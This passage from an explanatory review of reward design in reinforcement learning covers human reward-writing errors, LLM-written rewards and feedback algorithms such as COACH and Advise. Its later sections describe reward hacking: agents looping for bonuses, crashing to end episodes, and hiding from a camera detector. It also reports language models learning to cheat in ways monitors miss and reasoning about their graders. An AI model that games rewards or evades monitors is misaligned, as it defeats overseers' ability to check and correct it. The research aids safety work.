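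Booth and colleagues consider this way of thinking the main cause of the wrong rewards. In the sessions, 83% of participants talked about how good each state was compared with the others, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The same mismatch between comparing states and adding up rewards made the three-route robot prefer the longest route when a program added the operator's approval to its reward at every step.

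Almost all the participants (97%) added shaping even though every available algorithm could have learned from the plain score. Many also settled on a reward that suited only some algorithms. Booth and colleagues checked the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected reward scored about 138,000 over training with one of these algorithms, while the final choice scored about 1,000.

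That measure is generous, because a participant who tried four rewards had several chances to count as having rejected a better one. The computer experiments give stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners on 5,196 different rewards for the same game and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. They repeated this with other settings and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, so a reward that worked well with one discount factor was hardly more likely than any other to work well with the other.

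An operator who tunes a penalty until the robot behaves may have found a value that works only for one algorithm on one map. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward to define the task and another to help a particular algorithm learn it. The first can stay fixed while the second changes. They studied only one small game, though, and note that other tasks may produce different mistakes.

Inverse reward design has a related weakness because it assumes that designers make random errors around a good choice, whereas these participants made systematic errors. A robot that treated the drinking reward as evidence in this way would be relying on a false assumption about how people write rewards.

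### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write shaping terms. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave a model a description of a task and had it write a short program that computed the reward. They mostly used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and simple grid tasks in which the agent gets a reward only for finishing. They found three types of failure:

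- Reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program paid 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and finished about 5% of the time.
- Misunderstanding the environment, for example by treating the code for "turn left" as a direction of travel.
- Shaping too weak to affect learning, which was rarer.

To repair a faulty reward, their system trains an agent for 500 episodes and compares its average reward with its success rate. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 0.2 suggests flooding. If both are below 0.1, the shaping may be too weak. The system sends the diagnosis back to the language model, which revises the program up to three times.

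The table gives the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After repair | Written by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get past lava to a goal | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Find a key along a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
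| Cross four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Repair helped most where the agent had to complete several stages in order. On the lava task, which most resembles the three-route robot's, the model's shaping made the agent perform worse, and repair recovered only part of the loss. These scores count successes, so they don't measure how often the agents entered the lava.

Much of the improvement seems to come from telling the model what can go wrong. On the corridor task, a model that received only the agent's scores and a request to improve the reward reached 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common failures raised this to 70.7%, and adding the diagnosis of the particular fault raised it to 86.7%, though the last difference could be due to chance.

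Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a full description of the environment before the first draft, and tested them on two tasks. Repair raised the average in five of the six comparisons, for example from 84.2% to 99.9% for Claude Opus 5 on the corridor task, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An operator who uses a language model should probably work on the first prompt before building a repair system.

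The diagnosis can also be wrong. Simulated running tasks have no finish line, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. The system therefore reported reward hacking after every trial, and the language model removed parts of the reward that had been helping.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with the operator's

Training an agent is a slow way to test a reward, and a bad result may be the learning algorithm's fault. An operator can instead rank a few sample trips and check whether the reward puts them in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient, which is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

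(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the operator's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the operator's ranking. Without ties, the score is (P − Q) divided by the number of pairs.

Suppose the operator of the three-route robot ranks its choices from best to worst as route B, route C, staying at the start, and route A. These four choices form six pairs. The table compares each choice's average return under different hazard penalties.

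| Hazard penalty | Order under the reward | Pairs in the wrong order | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A, B, C, stay | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | B, A, C, stay | 2 | 0.33 |
| 6.5 | B, C, A, stay | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | B, C, stay, A | 0 | 1 |

With a penalty of 3, route B already scores highest, so testing the trained robot would reveal no problem. But crossing the hazard still scores higher than route C, so the robot would cross it if route B were closed.

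Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score when all the trips start in the same place and the potentials cancel. A hazard potential of −50 with no plain penalty would therefore score 0, the same as no mark. An operator can use the score as a quick test of whether an addition changes the best behaviour.

The score depends on the sample of trips. If the sample includes no trip through acid, a reward with no acid penalty can score a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trips that differ as much as possible, which they generate using agents partly trained on different rewards. In the food-and-water game, scores from 12 such trips closely matched scores from 1,200.

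They repeatedly asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for that game. The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking came from the game's own score, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander. One of the researchers had watched pairs of landings and picked the better landing in each pair. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% when the practitioner had seen only the returns for each pair. The groups had six and five people, and results varied widely within them. Even with the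 coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also built a method that learns a reward directly by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient.

An operator who finds a fault in the reward needn't discard all of it. Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and use people's choices between pairs of trips to learn a shaping term that corrects particular transitions. They observe that correcting a few transitions may be enough, and in their tests the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. For the robot with a hazard penalty of 2, only the step into the hazard needs correcting.

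### Counting dangerous visits separately

Rankings test the reward before training, but after training the operator needs a count of dangerous visits that doesn't depend on the reward. If the penalty and the count both rely on detecting yellow tape, both will miss the hazard when the tape comes off. A bump sensor, or a person watching recordings, would catch it. The acid spill is harder to catch, because an operator who never thought of acid won't count it either. The operator might notice it by watching whole trips, including ones with high returns.

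The operator also needs to count enough trips. A robot that slips on one trip in ten has about a 4% chance of completing 30 trips without a slip, so 30 clean trips are reasonable evidence that the risk is below 10%. Similar evidence that the risk is below 1% takes about 300 clean trips. The trips should include difficult layouts, since most of the wrong rewards in the food-and-water game passed the easy layouts.

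If a person or a filter can step in, the operator has to count interventions as well as accidents. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions and each time the automatic mode is switched off or a safety driver takes over. As Knox and colleagues point out, a cautious safety driver makes the car look worse on interventions and better on collisions. A robot that someone stops before the hazard on every trip has no accidents there, but it hasn't learned to stay out.

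## How operators' habits and errors distort the signal

An operator who knows what is dangerous can still send a misleading signal, because people don't use rewards in the way most learning algorithms assume. Q-learning treats a reward as an amount to collect, so +1 counts the same on the first day of training as on the last. People also use praise and criticism to encourage, explain and comment on progress, but the agent receives all of this only as a number.

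### Encouragement and guidance

In *Reinforcement learning with human teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had untrained people teach a simulated robot a new task by rewarding it in real time. The teachers gave more positive feedback than negative, possibly to motivate the robot, and used rewards to guide its future actions as well as to judge past ones. In a 2008 follow-up paper, Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to encourage the robot. Positive and negative feedback then became more balanced, which suggests that some of the earlier praise was encouragement.

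Encouragement can change which route is best. If a program adds it to the reward at every step, longer routes collect more of it, as route C collected the most approval in the earlier example.

TAMER doesn't add up feedback over a route, but encouragement can still cause the robot to keep choosing a dangerous one. If the operator praises the robot just for setting off, and it happens to have chosen route A, which crosses the hazard, the predicted feedback for that choice rises above 0. The prediction for the untried routes is still 0, so the robot keeps taking route A.

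An operator who presses "good" to guide the robot's next action can reward the wrong one. If the robot has turned towards the hazard and the operator presses "good" to suggest turning towards route B, the program applies the reward to the turn towards the hazard.

### Rewards as messages

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people give an agent rewards as something to collect or as messages about what is correct. In the study, 39 people were each asked to teach 24 virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Each dog took one step on a 3 × 3 grid, and together the steps covered every possible move. Participants responded to each step with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1), through doing nothing (0), to a few treats (+1).

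Ho and colleagues then calculated how an agent that maximised these rewards would behave. With γ at 0.99, the responses of 38 of the 39 participants would have led it to return to tiles it had already visited. One loop ran up the path, through the garden and back to the start. The average responses to the loop's six steps added up to +1.20, so an agent that repeated it forever would collect about 20, compared with at most 4 for taking the four correct steps to the house.

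The participants could have misjudged how a dog weighs praise against punishment, so Ho and colleagues also asked them which combinations of the two a dog would prefer to nothing. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would enjoy. Another 80 people used sliders labelled either with only physical rewards and punishments or with only praise and scolding. In the first group, 36 of 40 people created such a loop, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

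The participants mostly followed one of two strategies. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Sixteen rewarded any step along the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden, in effect marking states as safe or dangerous. The rewards for safe tiles created the loops, since penalties alone can't give a loop a positive total reward. Operators who mark states this way should probably mark only the dangerous ones and rely on the task reward to encourage progress.

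In further experiments, people taught a dog that improved over time, and then trained real learning algorithms. Some maximised the feedback, while others used it to infer what the teacher wanted. Ho and colleagues report a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate across all the experiments. An earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), found the same bias for isolated actions and for a learner taught over time.

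The slider experiment with 39 people found no bias towards praise, with an average response of −0.03. Participants had to respond to every step, including many wrong steps, which may explain why the results differ from Thomaz's. An operator who chooses when to respond may behave differently.

Operators who think of punishment as a message may set penalties too small to change an agent's behavior. *Punishment* (2020) reports that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the recipient to work as well as one that does, as long as it communicates. An operator with this expectation might give the three-route robot a penalty of 1 for entering the hazard, which is less than the 2.2 needed to stop it crossing. The paper's experiments concern how people influence each other, so applying the finding to operators training agents is an inference.

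### Feedback that depends on recent behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action on its own or against what the agent usually does. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. The first two of three episodes differed between groups of workers. In the third, every dog took the same route, which avoided the forbidden cells but wasn't the shortest.

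| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Average feedback on the first step of the last episode (−50 to 50) |
| --- | --- |
| Walked through the forbidden cells | +9.8 |
| Took the same safe but slow route | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it if it wasn't. The improving group differed significantly from the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

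MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average return from state s under that policy. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose the operator of the three-route robot thinks entering the hazard is as bad as losing 60 units of reward. By that standard, route A returns −53, route B −1 and route C 0.4. The table shows the feedback an operator would give if the feedback matched the advantage exactly.

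| Robot's usual route | Feedback for A | Feedback for B | Feedback for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | +52 | +53.4 |
| B | −52 | 0 | +1.4 |
| C | −53.4 | −1.4 | 0 |

The operator praises route B while the robot usually crosses the hazard, then criticises it once the robot has learned route C. Praise for route C falls to 0 as the robot adopts it. An algorithm designed for one fixed reward per route would treat these changes as contradictions.

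### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to learn from this kind of feedback. It doesn't estimate rewards. The operator's feedback f directly changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that would increase this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent getting feedback more often on the actions it takes more often.

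For example, suppose the robot chooses route A 80% of the time and route B 20%. If α is 0.5 and the operator gives +1 after route B, a standard version of the policy raises route B's probability to about 36%. Once that probability reaches 90%, another +1 raises it only to about 91%. Feedback of 0 leaves the policy unchanged, so the operator can stop praising route B without making the robot less likely to choose it.

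TAMER can forget learned behavior in this situation because it treats each press as a sample of the correct value. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a robot. They used many rapid presses to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and they also trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed, and the trainer rewarded it with one press. It then moved forward. For instance, if the predicted feedback was 5 for staying and 4 for moving, a press of +1 with α at 0.5 would lower the prediction for staying to 3, below the prediction for moving.

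They also compared three algorithms on a small grid with forbidden cells between the start and the goal. A program supplied three kinds of feedback, and each combination ran 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the goal, penalty for forbidden cells | learned well | could fail to learn | did poorly unless feedback also affected earlier actions |
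| The same, plus a reward for each correct action | failed, because it collected rewards in loops | best | nearly as good |
| The advantage of each action | still failing after 100 episodes in 14% of runs | never improved in 29% of runs | best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback its designers had assumed, so an operator's habits should influence the choice of algorithm. COACH learned five behaviours on a real robot in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers.

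COACH comes with a proof that it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the feedback matches the advantage on average. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that it can still behave suboptimally with advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges whether the feedback represents advantages, ordinary rewards or judgements of whether each action is correct.

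### Fading, fatigue and delay

If the operator's presses are added to the reward, the robot can unlearn good behavior when the praise fades. Suppose the operator doesn't mark the hazard on route A but adds 3 whenever the robot chooses route B. Route B then returns 8 and route A returns 7. If the operator stops pressing once the robot behaves well, the robot's estimate for route B drops to 5 and it goes back to route A.

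A fixed penalty for the hazard doesn't have this problem if a program applies it. If a person applies it by pressing a key, the average penalty depends on how often they notice the robot entering the hazard. With a penalty of 10, the robot prefers route A if the operator catches fewer than about 22% of its entries, and with a penalty of 3, that threshold rises to about 74%.

Several earlier studies found that trainers gave less feedback as training went on. MacGlashan and colleagues note that either fatigue or the agent's improvement could explain this. Fatigue can't easily explain why one group in their experiment rewarded a step that another group punished, but it could still reduce feedback in longer sessions. Only the decline in feedback is well established; the idea that a tired operator lets a robot return to danger is inferred from the arithmetic above.

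The evidence on delay is better than the evidence on encouragement and policy-dependent feedback, which is older and comes mostly from small virtual tasks. Those two effects may be larger or smaller with today's robots. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so feedback could arrive 6 to 24 decisions late. If a robot enters the hazard and immediately backs out, much of the punishment may be assigned to backing out. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 driving and humanoid experiments, described earlier, suggest that delay remains a problem for newer methods.

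### Recent accidents and disagreements

An operator may also overreact to a recent accident. A robot on route B has a 65% chance of slipping at least once in ten trips, so an operator who set the penalty with that risk in mind has no reason to change it after one slip. But the operator might still raise the penalty from 10 to 200, and the robot would then stay at the start. These studies didn't test whether operators react this way.

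Operators can also disagree about how bad a danger is. Suppose one sets the penalty for a hazard at 0 and wants the agent to take route A, while another sets it at 60 and wants route C. If the penalties are averaged to 30, the agent takes route B, which neither operator wanted.

Ho and colleagues found some evidence that people disagree about how much reward makes up for a punishment. They asked participants, who had all used the same slider for the same task, whether a dog would prefer one shock followed by one biscuit to nothing. Sixteen said it would, sixteen said it would prefer nothing, and seven said it wouldn't care. The researchers told everyone which tiles were forbidden, so the experiment didn't measure disagreement about which states are dangerous.

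### Which methods designers find natural

Operators who write a shaping term as a program don't have to react in time, but they still have to turn what they know into numbers. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, studied 51 designers, 48 of them computer science students with little experience of reinforcement learning and three of them experts. They compared three ways of giving an agent knowledge:

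- reward shaping
- abstraction, which simplifies the description of each state
- similarity, which lets experience of one state and action also update others that the designer considers alike.

In the main comparison, 32 students had up to 45 minutes for each method, in sessions a week apart. Half worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase prey on a grid, and half on a version of Super Mario. The table shows how many of the 16 agents beat a plain Q-learner during or after training, and how appropriate the students rated each method, from 1 to 10.

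| Method | Pursuit, better agents | Pursuit, rating | Mario, better agents | Mario, rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward shaping | 15 | 7.1 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Abstraction | 11 | 7.3 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Similarity | 14 | 5.7 | 3 | 8.3 |

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that reward shaping is the most natural method for most designers, but students who worked on Mario rated it lowest. The students had little time for such a complicated game, and each test took up to half a minute.

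The difference between the games also matters for danger marks. In Pursuit, 14 of the 16 students rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey, and this simple idea worked very well. In Mario, rewarding movement to the right isn't enough, because Mario also has to avoid enemies and gaps. People may find it natural to reward progress but much harder to balance it against several dangers.

More effort didn't necessarily produce better shaping functions. The Mario expert reported that his first or second was the best and that later ones got worse. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen and found that the first worked best.

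### Treating feedback as evidence

An algorithm can model how people make mistakes instead of requiring them to give better rewards. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, which treats each "right" or "wrong" label as evidence about the best action. Wu and Lin later used the Advise formula for their records of human behaviour.

Advise assumes that each label is correct with probability C, called its consistency. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action, the probability that the action is right is

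C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C at 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals, it is 0.5, the same as with no labels. If two operators disagree about a dangerous action, their labels therefore cancel out, although the disagreement might be a good reason for caution.

The full method assumes that only one action is right in each state. For each action, it multiplies the probability from the labels by the agent's own estimate that the action is best. Suppose a robot is choosing between routes A and B, and estimates from experience that route A has a 90% chance of being best. The operator approves of route B once and disapproves of route A once. With C at 0.8, these labels favour route B by 16 to 1. Combining them with its own estimate, the robot takes route B 64% of the time. If more experience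 raises its confidence in route A to 99%, it takes route B only 14% of the time.

As with action biasing, an operator who wants to overrule the task reward has to keep up the feedback or penalise the hazard.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program as the teacher. They compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and adding feedback to the reward. Each entry in the table is the gain in total reward over a learner without feedback, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward.

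| Labels | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Added to reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
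| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise never did much worse than learning without feedback, though it wasn't always the best method. It had an advantage in these tests because it was given the true consistency, while the other methods kept settings that Griffith and colleagues had tuned for perfect labels. In another test, where the true consistency was 0.8, Advise learned almost as if it had no feedback when the estimate was set to 0.55. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating consistency can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

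The program's errors were random, so they tended to cancel out over many labels, but a real operator who wrongly believes that a dangerous action is safe will repeat the error. With C at 0.8, Advise calculates a probability of about 98% that the action is right after three mistaken approvals, and more labels from the same person would only raise that probability.

Advise learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, but Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) developed algorithms that also model the trainer's strategy, including what silence means. Suppose an operator stays silent after 90% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence raises the probability that it was right to 82%. If the operator instead usually praises right actions and ignores wrong ones, silence suggests the action was wrong. A model like this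 could make fatigue more dangerous, since it might treat a tired operator's silence as approval of entering the hazard.

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, model the operator as comparing the agent with the operator's own safe policy, not with the agent's current one. If the operator would take route B and considers the hazard as bad as losing 10, route A always scores 7 below route B, and route C 3.1 below it. The feedback therefore no longer changes as the agent improves, and the operator doesn't have to keep track of the agent's current policy. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent can also pause and ask the operator to choose between two actions or reject both as too dangerous. Frye and Feige used a program that gave perfect answers, and they say that experiments with real people are needed to find out whether human feedback fits the model.

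## How agents exploit the added reward

Even when an operator marks the right states and gives consistent feedback, the agent may behave badly because it finds an unforeseen way to collect the added reward. Many of these exploits come from how rewards add up over an episode, and the operator can find them before training with simple arithmetic.

### Loops

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

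Ng and colleagues describe a similar failure in a football-playing agent. David Andre and Astro Teller added a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in football. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test tasks from DeepMind, shows the problem on a grid of a few cells. A boat is supposed to go around a track clockwise, and it earns a reward whenever it enters an arrow tile in that direction. It can also collect the reward by moving back and forth over one arrow tile, without completing a lap.

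The three-route robot can do the same if it is free to turn back partway along a route. With the hazard penalty still at 10, route B returns 4 and route C returns 0.9. The operator prefers route C and adds a bonus of 3 each time the robot enters a "safe" cell on it. Stepping out of the cell and back in subtracts 2 for the two steps and adds 3 for the bonus, so the robot gains 1 with each loop.

If an episode can last 100 steps, the best policy goes in and out of the cell 45 times and then drives to the goal with one step to spare. Its return is 48.9, compared with 3.9 for a single trip along route C.

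With discounting and no time limit, the best policy either skips the loop or repeats it forever. At γ = 0.9, looping forever from the safe cell is worth about 4.2. Driving straight to the goal is worth about 5.4 from three steps away and 3.9 from four, so the robot loops forever if the safe cell is four or more steps from the goal. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 49, more than driving to the goal is worth from any cell.

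A smaller bonus doesn't help, because route C beats route B only if the bonus exceeds 3.1, but the loop is unprofitable only if the bonus is below 2. The operator could instead put a bonus of 1.6 on each of two cells that aren't next to each other. Route C would then return 4.1, and the robot would lose 2 and gain only 1.6 each time it went back to either cell. Giving a larger bonus only on the first visit would also work, but the robot's state would then have to include whether it had already been there. A penalty of 4 on the cell beside the hazard is simpler, and it can't create a profitable loop.

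If the operator instead gives the safe cell a potential of 3, the robot gains 3 on entering and loses 3 on leaving, so the loop's total reward is −2, from the step penalties alone. But route B remains best, so the robot still doesn't take route C, the one the operator wants.

Live feedback can create the same loops when a program adds it to the reward, especially if the operator praises more than they criticise.

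An agent can learn an exploit even when the exploit isn't optimal. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents earned reward for reducing simulated needs, and one easy action reset those needs. They learned to take that action and stopped solving the task, although solving the task was optimal under that reward.

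The three-route robot could make this mistake if γ were 0.9 and the safe cell were three steps from the goal. Driving to the goal is worth 5.4 and looping only 4.2, but a robot that finds the loop first and explores little may never learn that driving to the goal is worth more. Operators therefore still have to watch what the agent learns, even when they have calculated the best policy.

### Early endings

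If the operator raises the penalty for each step to make a robot hurry, the robot is more likely to drive into a hazard to end the episode.

Suppose the hazard ends the episode with a penalty of 10, standing still brings the same penalty as moving, and episodes last up to 100 steps. Any slip on route B happens at the third step, and the reward for reaching the goal is still 10. The table shows the average returns.

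| Cost per step | Route A, into the hazard | Route B | Route C | Stay at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −12 | 3.2 | about 0.8 | −100 |
| 4 | −18 | −11.2 | about −26 | −400 |
| 8 | −26 | −30.4 | about −62 | −800 |

Crashing becomes the best policy once the step penalty exceeds about 6.4. An operator who tuned the hazard penalty with a step penalty of 1 and later raised the step penalty to 8 would therefore break a reward that used to work. With a step penalty of 8, the hazard penalty would have to exceed about 14.9 to make route B best again.

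In general, suppose an agent can either crash at once or work for n more steps, lose c on each and then collect g. Crashing is better if the crash penalty is less than

nc − g

If the penalty for one step is larger than the penalty for a crash, even an agent one step from finishing will crash unless the reward for finishing makes up the difference.

The operator can remove the incentive to crash by penalizing a crashed robot at every remaining step of the episode. If the robot crashes after 2 of 100 steps and the penalty is 8 per step, this adds 98 × 8 = 784 to its total penalty. The total for crashing is then 810, slightly more than for standing still. A large enough permanent penalty, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, has the same effect.

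### Lingering

A bonus for staying safe can make an agent avoid finishing its task, because finishing ends the episode and stops the bonus. Suppose the three-route robot loses 1 per step and earns a bonus of 1.2 for each step that ends outside the hazard. One step from the goal, it can finish and collect 10 − 1 + 1.2 = 10.2. If it wanders outside the hazard forever instead, it gains 0.2 per step, a discounted total of 20 when γ is 0.99, so the best policy never enters the goal.

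Any bonus above about 1.1 has this effect at γ = 0.99. The threshold is about 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and about 1.01 at γ = 0.999, so a far-sighted agent will put off finishing forever for a tiny net reward per step. A goal reward above 19.8 would make the robot finish in this case, but the operator would have to increase it again whenever they raised γ.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a more general cause. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. The operator wants the robot to arrive undamaged, and staying in safe cells is only a way to achieve that. A bonus for each safe step rewards the robot for staying in safe cells even if it never arrives.

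Keeping the bonus smaller than the penalty applied at every step avoids the problem, because waiting still slightly lowers the robot's total reward. Penalizing each dangerous step is usually easier to get right, because it gives no reward for time spent elsewhere.

### Avoiding the detector

A program can subtract reward only for dangers it detects. If it relies on a camera to detect when a robot is in a hazard, it penalizes the robot only when the robot is both in the hazard and in the camera's view. The robot is usually in view when it is in the hazard, but an agent that learns from the penalty has an incentive to stay out of view when it enters.

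Suppose the penalty is 20, and the camera covers all of the hazard except a strip that takes one extra step to reach. Crossing in view of the camera returns −13, route B returns 3, and crossing on the unseen strip returns 6, so the robot crosses on the strip. Raising the penalty to 2,000 would lower route B's return and leave the unseen crossing at 6.

Partial coverage can fail in the same way. If the camera detects fewer than one in ten crossings on the strip but every slip on route B, the robot receives the penalty more often on route B. No penalty, however large, will then make route B the better choice, so the operator has to improve the detector.

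A robot with a table of estimates learns only that one strip leads to a higher return, without representing the camera at all. The same thing can happen when a person judges recordings, because behaviour that looks safe on the recording earns as much reward as behaviour that is safe. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that penalising detected cheating can teach a language model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

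An alternative, GRAFT, lets the model learn from detected cheating only in a separate set of parameters, which are removed after training. In small models with simple monitors, removing those parameters also prevented some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect.

### When a reward cannot be hacked

An operator might hope to find a penalty that is only roughly right but can never mislead the agent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost never possible. They compare a true reward, which measures what the operator wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent learns from. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

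proxy return of π′ > proxy return of π, but true return of π′ < true return of π

An agent can seem to improve while getting worse if it moves from a policy π to a policy π′ that scores higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. The proxy is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

They prove that if an agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are cases in which one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

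The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. By changing its probabilities slightly, an agent can take some of these actions a little more often and others a little less. If two rewards weight the actions differently, some of these changes will increase the return under one reward but not the other.

Suppose the operator thinks entering the hazard is as bad as losing 60, but sets the penalty at 55. Staying at the start still carries no penalty, and here the hazard doesn't end the episode.

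| Policy | True return, penalty 60 | Proxy return, penalty 55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always route C | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Always stay at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Always route B | −1 | −0.5 |
| Always route A | −53 | −48 |
| Route B on 40% of trips, route C on the rest | −0.16 | 0.07 |

Both rewards rank the first four policies in the same order, so a trajectory alignment coefficient based on those four would be 1, the maximum. But the mixed policy scores higher than staying at the start under the proxy reward and lower under the true reward. The penalty of 55 is therefore hackable, as is every other penalty except 60.

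Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it changes every policy's return by the same constant. An imperfect penalty can also be unhackable if the agent has only a fixed, finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. For example, the penalty of 55 is unhackable if the robot can't mix its four choices.

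Approximate penalties can still be useful. The theorem concerns only whether the rewards rank some pair of policies differently, not how large the disagreement is or how likely training is to find it. In the example, the best policy under the proxy is still route C, the route the operator wants. The danger comes during training, or when training stops early. A robot that moves from staying at the start to the mixed policy raises its shaped return from 0 to 0.07 while its true return falls to −0.16. A rising shaped return is therefore weak evidence that the robot is getting safer.

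### Language models that side with their grader

The robots and simulated bicycles collect reward without learning where it comes from. But language models can learn about graders, the programs or models that score their outputs, and some now reason about them explicitly.

A model that aims to satisfy its grader is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

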